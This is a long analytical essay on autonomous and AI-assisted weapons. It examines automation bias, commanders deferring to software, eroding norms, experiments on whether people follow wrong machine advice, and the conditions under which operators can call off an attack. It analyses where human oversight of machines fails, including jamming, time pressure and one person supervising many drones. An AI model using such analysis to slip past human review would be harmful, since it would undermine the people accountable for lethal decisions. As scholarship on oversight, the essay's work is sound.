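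Schwarz describes three limits on the operator, the first of which is cognitive. People reason slowly and deliberately about hard or unfamiliar problems, and quickly and automatically about routine ones. When they reason automatically, they set aside doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. Following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, she argues that the faster and more autonomous a system is, the less its operator will reason deliberately. People also tend to treat an opaque machine as an expert with good reasons for its advice, and themselves as novices.

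Operators are also limited by what they can know. If a commander orders a doubtful attack, the operator usually knows something about that commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and can use it to decide whether to object. Operators seldom know as much about a program. Schwarz cites an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers who built it had picked the training pictures to produce that mistake, so the example shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

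In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine works faster than its makers can follow, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". A machine's autonomy is therefore reversible in practice only if someone understands the situation in time to use the off switch.

Schwarz suspects that the long-term result may be moral deskilling, in which people who seldom have to think through a decision to kill get worse at doing so. This is the most worrying of her claims and the one with the least evidence for it. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an officer still weighs a killing properly, although they know how to measure whether a gunner can still aim without a computer.

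### Judging people and machine together

If software affects the judgement that is supposed to control it, testing the software and the operator separately may miss the problem. In *Human–machine autonomies*, Weber and Suchman (2016) want to strengthen the case against automating weapons by "expanding the frame or unit of analysis". They start from the legal premise that killing in war can be lawful only if attackers can tell combatants from non-combatants. On this approach, the question is whether people and machines together can make that distinction. Control belongs to the whole arrangement, and a change in any part, such as a faster display or a smaller crew, can weaken that control.

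Schwarz discusses a civilian example from 2016, when a Tesla's software failed to detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. The driver, who had been relying on the software and was distracted, did not brake and died. An attentive driver would probably have seen the trailer. Testing the software alone would have revealed the blind spot but not the driver's inattention, and testing drivers alone would not have predicted the crash.

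With a wider frame, it is hard to know where to stop. In a summary of Suchman's work, the Social Science Research Council acknowledges that anyone who studies such a system has to draw a boundary somewhere. In a chapter of *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Suchman extends the boundary further, from military operations to democratic governance. Once the system includes programmers, ministers and voters, it is very hard to say what any particular weapon has changed.

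Looking beyond the single machine can also help the other side. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Jan Maarten Schraagen defends military AI using human factors, the study of how people work with machines. He points out that hundreds of people may spend months on a targeting process before anyone releases a weapon. They set the task, the conditions and the constraints, so looking only at what happens after activation hides most of the human control. He compares this to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the hospital's organisation caused. Schraagen agrees with Weber and Suchman that the single machine is the wrong thing to study, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Studying the whole system doesn't settle their dispute, because what matters is whether the people in it catch mistakes.

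### Commanders who stop deciding

Dominique Lambert, in *The Humanization of Robots*, worries about political and military leaders as much as operators. He argues that a machine's speed and its handling of information can "dazzle" its users until they abandon decisions to it. He compares this to high-frequency trading, where several governments have regulated the speed of transactions. Leaders give up deciding out of admiration for the machine, not because anyone orders them to, and they may feel well advised throughout.

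Lambert points to two consequences. First, the chain of command becomes unclear, because someone must have the standing to oppose the machine's recommendations. If a general trusts the system, a lieutenant who doubts a recommendation is in effect doubting the general. Second, people forget the assumptions behind the program. Lambert mentions risk-assessment software that neglects very rare but catastrophic events. A commander who has seen such a program work well for two years has had little reason to remember that it neglects them.

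Lambert also disagrees with Dumouchel about responsibility. He expects governments to use the machine to avoid it. After civilians die, a government can blame a malfunction and call for one expert report after another until the trial stalls. Dumouchel expects governments to claim their attacks openly. Both could be right if governments claim the successes and blame the machine for the failures.

Lambert offers no evidence that officers are dazzled by these machines, and some evidence points the other way. Dumouchel reports strong resistance in the US military to using these systems fully autonomously. Many officers doubt that they can trust them in combat, and the air force, which pilots dominate, opposes fully autonomous combat aircraft. Pilots have their own position to protect, so their opposition isn't purely a judgement about the technology. Still, it suggests that officers don't automatically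 become fascinated with these machines. But scepticism may be easiest before a machine has built up a long record of being right.

### How routine changes the standard

Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, study a slower change, in what armed forces and states consider acceptable. They define norms as standards of appropriateness and argue that practice can set them without a treaty or even a debate. When an army keeps using a new capability in a particular way, others come to see that use as normal and judge the next use by the new standard. Their main precedent is the armed drone, which no treaty bans as a category. Having drones appears to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states, a departure from earlier understandings.

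The same could happen to human control. The United States has objected that many guided weapons already in service would fail a requirement of "meaningful human control". This is close to what Bode and Huelss describe, because it lets existing weapons set the standard they would be judged by. Dumouchel cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, that autonomous weapons in use are presumed legal because they have drawn no strong public condemnation and no challenge in an international court. Air defence crews have worked with automation for decades, which gives researchers their longest record for checking whether control erodes in this way.

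Practice can also tighten norms. Bode and Huelss recount that states regulated or stigmatised submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons after using them, and banned blinding lasers before the lasers were fully operational. One likely difference is visibility, since the public could see what gas did to soldiers in the First World War but would not notice a review shrinking from ten minutes to one. The effect of drones is also hard to separate from the politics around them, because the United States might have pursued targeted killing after 2001 without them.

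Renic and Schwarz draw on the social psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how routine could weaken restraint inside an organisation. In the 1970s, Kelman asked how ordinary people come to take part in massacres, and he named three processes. Authorisation lets people hand their moral judgement to a legitimate authority. Routinisation reduces how often anyone has to make a decision and keeps attention on the details of the job. Dehumanisation strips victims of their standing as people, and Kelman thought it damaged the perpetrators too.

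Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons change operators, commanders and institutions. In their account, authorisation comes from the machine's apparent neutrality and superiority, which affects people of any rank. Routinisation affects both operators, who concentrate on their own step, and the organisation, which divides design, programming and the setting of limits among people who never see the result. Dehumanisation follows from classifying people by patterns in data.

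Critics point to the Vietnam War and the US drone programme. In Vietnam, the Pentagon measured success by counting enemy dead, and an American medic recalled "a real incentivizing of death". Officially, the US drone programme first targeted confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but its standards slipped as the killing became routine. An intelligence source said analysts stopped using a target's name and spoke of a "selector" instead. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

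But people chose the targets in both cases, so the cases show what routine can do without any autonomous weapon. Renic and Schwarz accept this, and they also deny any moral equivalence between these weapons and the genocides they discuss. They claim that the weapons intensify an old process, which their cases make plausible but cannot prove. Obama went on to say that he had imposed substantial reforms, and if that is right, an institution can notice the drift and resist it.

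### Other weapons change people too

The argument that robotic weapons are not just tools because they change their users may be too broad, since it would apply to every tool an army has. Soldiers with rifles fight differently from soldiers with pikes, and a general with a radio commands differently from one who relies on messengers.

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, gives precedents that support this objection. One is the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Another is reconnaissance by fire, in which troops shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding without knowing who is there. In both cases, people attack targets they have not individually identified. Like McFarland, Heller holds that an autonomous weapon only carries out rules that people wrote.

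Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that AI systems identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics than a naval mine does, and with far more autonomy. They add that a soldier who fires into a treeline still understands what it means to kill someone, while a machine does not. The first point is a real difference of degree, but the second is about what the machine lacks, so it does not help show that the soldier has changed.

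Schwarz's earlier argument gives the critics a better answer. Whereas a rifle changes what a soldier can hit, target-recommendation software influences the judgement its operator needs to catch its mistakes, so the software can cause both an error and the operator's failure to notice it. This narrower reply applies to machines that find, rank or interpret targets, and hardly at all to a missile that steers itself towards something a pilot has already identified.

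Scouts and intelligence analysts also shape what a commander believes, and they are often wrong. A fair test would compare how an officer treats advice from software with how the same officer treats advice from a human analyst. If officers question both equally, the critics have found a general weakness of staff work that isn't specific to machines. Schwarz's point about knowing a commander's prejudices is a reason to expect a difference, but it remains a prediction.

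### Frightened and tired soldiers

Heller mainly argues that critics compare the machine with an idealized soldier, when real soldiers are afraid, angry and exhausted. He lists human biases such as overconfidence, stereotyping and looking for evidence that confirms a first guess, and he doubts that training removes them. He concludes that, for compliance with the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". Some evidence supports him. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite work by Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, which found that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

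Critics first reply that rage is only one source of atrocity. The Vietnam body count was a calm, numerical policy, and a machine without anger would not have prevented it. Lambert thinks those who favor machines for their lack of emotion give up on people too early. In his view, a soldier with a good moral education can interrupt violence as a fuse interrupts a current, even in a critical situation.

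Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. Some of his figures came from companies, including an object-recognition score of 94.78% and a figure of nearly 95% from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither is much evidence of how well a machine would perform on a battlefield. But this criticism will weaken as recognition software improves, which it has been doing quickly. The feedback reply does not depend on this criticism, since people might check a very accurate machine even less.

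Heller's case also creates a problem for the tool argument. If people are as biased as he says, they bring the same biases to supervising a machine. He accepts this, at least in part, and does not think a human on the loop would cure the problems of autonomous weapons. His defense of the weapons therefore gives up much of the reassurance that human control was meant to provide. A government cannot comfortably use his argument for autonomous weapons while promising that a person will always catch the errors of semi-autonomous ones.

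For weapons that leave approval to a person, the relevant case is a person working with a machine, not either one alone. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), part of the same exchange, disputes the contrast between the two, and Heller responded to all his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Schwarz and Renic cite a report that users of Project Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. The useful comparison for an officer working at that rate is the same officer, equally tired, working through fewer targets without the software, rather than an angry nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint.

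### Whether training and design can fix it

A defender can accept all of these effects and treat them as engineering problems, which is roughly Schraagen's position. He would respond to an operator's mistake by redesigning the system before retraining or dismissing the person. He also wants designers to test weapons with people in the loop and keep evaluating them after deployment. On this view, automation bias is a product fault, like a badly placed switch, and armies can reduce it.

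He concedes two problems that human-factors researchers have known about for years. One is deskilling, and the other, which the engineer Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum, is that the better the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over when they have to. An army that improves its software may therefore weaken its human backup, even if the software is well designed.

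Schwarz accepts that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome the cognitive limits, but she doubts whether operators will get that experience. Software with AI needs frequent updates, and after each one, operators may be wrong about how it behaves and where it fails. An army could freeze the software for months and retrain its crews before each new version. But the enemy could use those months to learn how to deceive the old version, so in a long war the army would be under pressure to install updates before retraining its crews.

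Some proponents argue that an average person with a machine and a good process will outperform either a strong machine alone or a strong person with a poor process. Renic and Schwarz object that this argument only makes sense to someone who has already accepted that the machine's logic should govern killing. Their objection is moral, so better results in training would not change their minds, and it will not persuade anyone who mainly wants fewer wrong attacks.

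### Which claims evidence can test

Several steps in these arguments are not empirical. No experiment can decide where to draw the boundary around a human-machine unit, or whether it is enough that a president is responsible in principle. The claims about changed behaviour are different, because each could turn out to be false:

| Claim | Who changes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators check less when software advises them (Schwarz) | Operator | They catch as many planted errors with the software as without it |
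| Leaving the task to a machine erodes skill (Schraagen) | Operator | Crews can still do the task by hand after months of relying on it |
| Impressive machines lead commanders to stop deciding (Lambert) | Commander | They reject its bad advice as often after a long run of good advice as before |
| Decisions move up the chain of command (Dumouchel) | Institution | Senior officers intervene no more often than they did with crewed aircraft |
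| Repeated use lowers the accepted standard of control (Bode and Huelss) | Institution | Review times and rules hold steady as use grows |
| Routine weakens restraint (Renic and Schwarz) | All three | Targeting standards stay the same as attacks multiply |

Researchers can test the first claim in an afternoon with volunteers and a set of images. Testing the claims about institutions requires years of records showing who approved what and how long they took, which armies rarely publish.

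## Experiments on whether people defer to machines

Psychologists and political scientists have run several experiments on whether people defer to machines, first with students and the general public and more recently with military personnel. In the usual design, a person identifies a target, receives a second opinion from a machine, and may then change the answer. The results range from participants giving up their own judgement most of the time to participants ignoring the machine. How much they deferred seems to depend largely on how well they could see the target themselves.

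### A robot that advised at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, presented their task as a drone warfare simulation. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, which participants did not know was random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They did this twelve times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

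In the first experiment, with 135 people at a university, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy was only 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. This can happen because only one side of a disagreement is right. If a person is right 65% of the time, a robot that disagrees at random is right in only about 35% of their disagreements, so deferring to it usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

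The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to a talking humanoid 67.9% of the time and to a machine that only displayed text 65.1% of the time. People's doubt about their own judgment mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who deferred. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right.

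Their behaviour was less foolish than it looks from these figures, since someone who is unsure should often change their mind when a more capable partner disagrees. Their mistake was to assume the robot was more capable, even though it had introduced itself as fallible. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that a robot is more persuasive than a colleague.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

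*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared advice from a human analyst with advice from an AI algorithm in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The analyst or algorithm then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

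People changed their answer 23% of the time. The human adviser changed more minds than the AI when both were well tested, but fewer when both were still in testing. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after its advice about 20% of the time, those with somewhat more switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

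Switching is a rough measure of automation bias, though, because the advice was often right. The people with the most background may have rejected good advice as well as bad. There were also few experts, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any source.

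### Cadets and soldiers

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where anyone could find the right answer by checking the picture against the guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in about 8% of cases and the civilians in about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

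The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. The civilians' switching varied little with either factor. The researchers suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at the task or tried harder, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores removes part of this difference, but it cannot separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the effect of its admissions.

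People can also make the opposite error and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of trials in both groups, far more often than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high, because it appears to count every round in which the AI was right and the person did not switch. Many of those people would already have had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues note that the measure cannot fully distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

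Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross, and Ryan Shandler built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

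This study comes close to making the comparison that the critics' argument needs, and its result goes against them. The soldiers trusted the program less than a human source, whereas Schwarz's argument suggests that operators would question a program less than a commander whose prejudices they know. But officers who approve fewer of the machine's targets don't necessarily catch more of its mistakes, since a wary officer may reject good and bad targets alike. The result is also hard to reconcile with press reports of very rapid approvals in Gaza, unless officers behave differently at war than in a study.

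Australian officer cadets in one experiment seem to have ignored the machine altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets operate a simulated remote gun that protected soldiers on reconnaissance. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

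The labels made no detectable difference. The researchers think the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels little weight. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the difference from Holbrook's results makes sense because the Australian cadets could look at the stranger for themselves, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. The correct labels also prevented no detectable number of mistakes, so an army that bought such a system to protect civilians would have seen no benefit in this test.

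Most of these sessions were short, but in *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Saving all the civilians would mean about six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers about four million. After written advice to minimise total deaths, 48.8% of the cadets with a robot adviser and 47.6% of those with a human adviser changed their answers.

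The advisers then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer. This dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the study could measure whether advice influenced the cadets but not whether it led them into error. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because they had thought about the dilemma for longer.

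None of the studies that compared human and machine advisers found that people consistently defer more to machines. This counts against critics who treat deference as a problem specific to machines, though software can still give officers far more recommendations to defer to than a human analyst could.

### Why people follow a machine

Checking a machine's suggestion takes effort, which seems wasted when the machine turns out to be right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. A targeting system that let officers approve with one click but made them write a paragraph to reject would create the same incentive to accept wrong suggestions.

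The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey explained deference in 2010 as a problem of attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People have limited attention and must choose where to direct it, and a machine that usually works does not seem to need much.

People check a machine less when it has a good record. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In other experiments, participants learn after each decision whether they and the machine were right, and they come to trust accurate machines more. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* covers work of this kind, including tasks with satellite images and simulated drones. Trusting a machine on its average record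 is reasonable, but the average can mislead when conditions change. A program that has been right for months in open desert may do much worse in a town, and its users may learn this slowly if nobody can visit the sites they attacked.

Time pressure has a smaller effect in these studies than one might expect. In the nine-country experiment, harder rounds raised switching by about three percentage points, but those rounds both gave participants less time and obscured the aircraft more, so either change could be the cause. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to answer and still deferred to the machine most of the time. The marked images were gone by then, so they had nothing left to check. Extra time helps reviewers if they can watch the video again, but not if they have only the machine's verdict.

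People can also see a machine's answer before they have formed a view. Fingerprint examiners use software that ranks possible matches from a database. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the ranking, and examiners still spent more time on whichever print came first. Software that gives officers a ranked list of targets could direct their attention in the same way. Holbrook's participants and the aircraft spotters answered before they received the machine's answer, so those experiments may underestimate deference to software that gives its answer first.

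Automation can also change how a team works. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes a study of flight crews, some with automated cues and others with only a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews that had them followed the wrong course more often and talked less before deciding. Armies often put several people on a targeting team so that one can catch another's mistake, but this safeguard weakens if they all look at the same screen and don't talk to each other.

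### What a reviewer's mistakes cost

Again, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* is the share of those that reviewers catch. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong (*e* = 0.1). Without review, all 10 pass. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors (*c* = 0.7), 3 pass. If they catch only 20% (*c* = 0.2), 8 pass, so there is technically a human in the loop, but review prevents only two wrong attacks.

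This leaves out the good recommendations that reviewers reject. If they reject a share *r* of the correct ones, the number lost from *N* recommendations is

*N* × (1 − *e*) × *r*.

The table adds invented values of *r* to the same example.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct targets rejected (of 90) | Wrong attacks approved | Wrong share of approved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
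| Careful | 7 | 9 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Deferential | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8.3% |
| Rejects 70% at random | 7 | 63 | 3 | 10% |

The last reviewer catches as many errors as the careful one without looking at any pictures. Fewer people die by mistake only because there are fewer attacks, and one in ten approved attacks is still wrong. A high catch rate therefore shows good judgement only if *c* is well above *r*, so the Israeli soldiers' algorithm aversion is not in itself reassuring.

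How cautious a reviewer should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with no review, the careful reviewer prevents 7 wrong attacks and gives up 9 correct ones. An air force choosing among buildings it could strike next week may lose little by delaying an attack, which would make the careful reviewer clearly preferable. On a ship under missile attack, wrongly rejecting a target may let a missile sink the ship. The same reviewer could therefore be too trusting for the air force and too sceptical for the ship.

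*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to calculate how much a human contributes to the outcome of a combined human-machine system. Roughly, if an observer could predict every result from the machine's output alone, the human has contributed nothing. Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets with some human involvement. They find that the human's share is often low even when the human has major functions, and conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can mislead. But they assume that the abilities of the human and the machine are known and stay the same. If operators check less as they get used to a system, a calculation based on their first month would overstate their contribution a year later.

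### What makes people check more

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises. Holbrook and colleagues recommend something similar for life-and-death decisions, citing an experiment in which such measures helped people who were planning healthy meals. Yet their own participants had already chosen an answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably helps people who have some evidence of their own much more than people who are guessing. It also takes time, and an army may have bought the software to make decisions faster.

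Explanations have mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the original video lets a reviewer check the answer, while a fluent paragraph of reasons may only make it sound better. In Israel, explanations reduced soldiers' aversion to the software and, according to the abstract, made them evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. Whether the software deserved the extra trust depends on how often its recommendations were right.

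Telling people how reliable a system is seems to help if the information is specific. West Point cadets relied less on an adviser that was still in testing. Holbrook's robot warned only that it could make mistakes, which is true of every adviser, and the warning did little good. Small changes of wording may also matter. In a target-labelling experiment reported in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people distrusted an automated agent most when it told them what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it said it had already marked the target and asked for their consent. The researchers suggest that "thinks" may prompt people to ask why. If so, a display that presents its output as a finished fact may discourage the checking that armies want.

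The evidence on experience and training is encouraging but indirect. People with the most AI background switched least in the nine-country survey, and the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. The researchers did not assign the training in either case. A better test would randomly give half of a unit a course on the system's known failures, then plant the same errors in everyone's work a few months later. It should also count the correct recommendations that each group rejects, because a course on failures might teach people to reject recommendations whether or not they are correct.

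Militaries already have that problem with some sensors. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) examines software that finds mines in sonar images. Designers set such software to flag anything suspicious, because a missed mine can destroy a ship. The many false alarms that result may make operators trust and use the software less, and may lead them to dismiss a real mine. A military that wants its operators to check carefully therefore needs to control false alarms as well as warn against trusting the software too much.

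### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Nobody could be hurt in these experiments, and no participant risked a court martial. Real stakes could make officers more careful, but they could also make deference more attractive, because an officer who follows the machine can share the blame if the attack goes wrong. Dobos and colleagues discuss this as "moral buffering", which a computer task without real stakes can barely test.

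The sessions were also brief. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, but the accurate systems that make people less vigilant do so over weeks or months. The error rates were unrealistic too. Holbrook's robot was no better than chance, and the aircraft advisers were right or wrong at random, whereas an army would hopefully scrap a system that was wrong half the time. None of these experiments tested the more tedious job of reviewing a system that makes one mistake in two hundred.

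Operators at war are often tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports on a simulated search for undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve performance while people were alert, but detection with the cues did not get worse as people tired. This gives some support to defenders who say that machines help exhausted soldiers. But tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying if preventing an attack on a wrongly identified target depends on how confident the operator is.

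The "AI" in most of these studies was a script. Researchers decided in advance when it would be wrong and gave it a label, a robot body or a sentence of advice. The results show how people react to something they believe is AI, but they are weak evidence of how people react to the language models of 2026, which can argue for an answer and respond to objections. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which people who got fluent help from such models felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. If the same happens in targeting, reviewers could feel that they had checked a recommendation when they had only read a good summary of it.

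Nearly all the designs also present a target and ask for a decision. They therefore test whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether people miss what the machine did not flag, which is the other half of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their experiment. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice to make. If software leaves a family's car out of its report on a street, the officer reviewing the strike has no wrong recommendation to catch.

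## Can people take control back?

An officer who notices a mistake still has to be able to stop the attack. Most of the experiments on deference ended once participants made a decision, so they could not test whether people can stop an action already under way. In war, a mistake may become obvious only after launch, and the argument that robotic weapons are just tools then depends on whether the officer can still call off the attack.

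### What a recall needs

Suppose a drone is two minutes away from a truck that an operator selected, and a school bus pulls up beside the truck. To call off the attack, five conditions have to hold at the same time:

1. A radio link still connects the operator to the drone.
2. Enough time remains to notice the bus, decide and send the order.
3. The operator understands the situation, including what the drone is about to do.
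4. The operator has the authority to abort, or can reach someone who has it.
5. The drone can still turn away or destroy itself somewhere harmless.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, makes a similar point about vetoes. It says that an autonomous weapon removes its user's discretion not to shoot, unless a supervisor has both the time and a mechanism to intervene. A rule that requires a deactivation mechanism doesn't ensure that the supervisor has time to use it.

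Because a recall needs all five conditions, it is less reliable than any one of them. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In practice the failures would probably cluster, since an enemy attack can bring jamming, haste and an overloaded operator at once. Clustering would raise the overall rate above 77%, but recall would be least likely to work in heavy fighting.

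Authority is probably the easiest condition to meet. An army can let its most junior operator abort an attack even if only a senior officer may approve one. The last condition depends on the weapon. A circling drone can turn away until late in its final dive, but nobody can divert an ordinary artillery shell.

### Losing the link

Jamming blocks a radio link with noise, and both armies in Ukraine use it. A drone that loses its link does whatever its programmers chose for that case, such as flying home, circling, crashing or carrying on. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, quotes the Pentagon's 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft. If such a weapon loses its link, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. So the drone in the example must not look for another truck,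 but the rule does not stop it from hitting the truck its operator already selected, even with the bus beside it.

Jamming is also one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) predicts that future drones will do more on their own so they can work where jamming makes direct control unreliable. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, describes a programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some of the programme's trials took place without communications or satellite navigation.

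The case for autonomy is therefore strongest where people are least able to call the machine back. In those cases, as with Horowitz's air-to-air missile, a defender of autonomy has to rely on the limits people set before launch.

### A time budget for a ship

Speed can make a recall impossible even with a perfect link. Suppose a ship detects an anti-ship missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 29 seconds (20,000 ÷ 680).

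The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. In this example, the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, its software takes 8 seconds to track and classify the object, and its interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second. These are illustrative round numbers, not figures for a real ship.

| Use of the time | Seconds | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from detection to the ship | | 29 |
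| Last 5 km, which the missile must not enter | 7 | 22 |
| Tracking and classification | 8 | 14 |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | 5 | 9 |

That leaves a person about nine seconds. In general, the time left is

(*D* − *d*) ÷ *v* − *d* ÷ *u* − *k*,

where *D* is the distance at detection, *d* the distance of the interception, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's speed and *k* the time for classification.

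The time left for the decision changes quickly with the assumptions. A missile that skims the waves stays below the radar's horizon for longer. If the ship detects it only 10 kilometres away, the time left is about minus six seconds, so the ship cannot destroy it 5 kilometres out even if nobody hesitates. Doubling the missile's speed at the original detection distance gives minus two seconds. Faster software helps the crew, since cutting classification to 3 seconds would leave 14 for the decision. This is a good argument for defenders, because automating one step can give people more time for another, but the navy might prefer to use those seconds to destroy the missile farther away.

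A crew can use its nine seconds to approve firing or to veto it. If the ship needs an officer's consent to fire, hesitating too long lets the missile through, whereas if the officer has only a veto, the ship fires when the officer does nothing. Barnes and colleagues describe a version of the veto arrangement for missile defence, in which an operator can override the system until a critical time limit, after which it acts automatically. With the figures above, that limit would come about 17 seconds after detection. If the crew could also destroy the interceptor in flight, they would have up to five more seconds to change their minds.

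All this assumes a single missile. If four arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, each gets just over two seconds.

### One operator, many machines

Supervising several machines also makes it harder to maintain situational awareness, the understanding of what each machine is doing. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling drones, divides situational awareness into perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A recall depends heavily on anticipation, because the operator has to see what a drone is about to do in time to prevent it.

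Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can control. In its simplest form, it is the time a drone can keep working after an instruction, divided by the time the operator needs to give one. If each drone works for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person could control six.

This assumes that the drones take turns. If all six need a decision at once, the last one waits 50 seconds. The 2017 Army review notes that such measures are useful only if the supervisor's attention follows a predictable schedule, which combat often makes impractical.

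One person supervised 100 robots in DARPA's field studies, according to *GURU*, though the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload. Directing 100 robots towards a goal is also easier than noticing that one is about to attack the wrong building.

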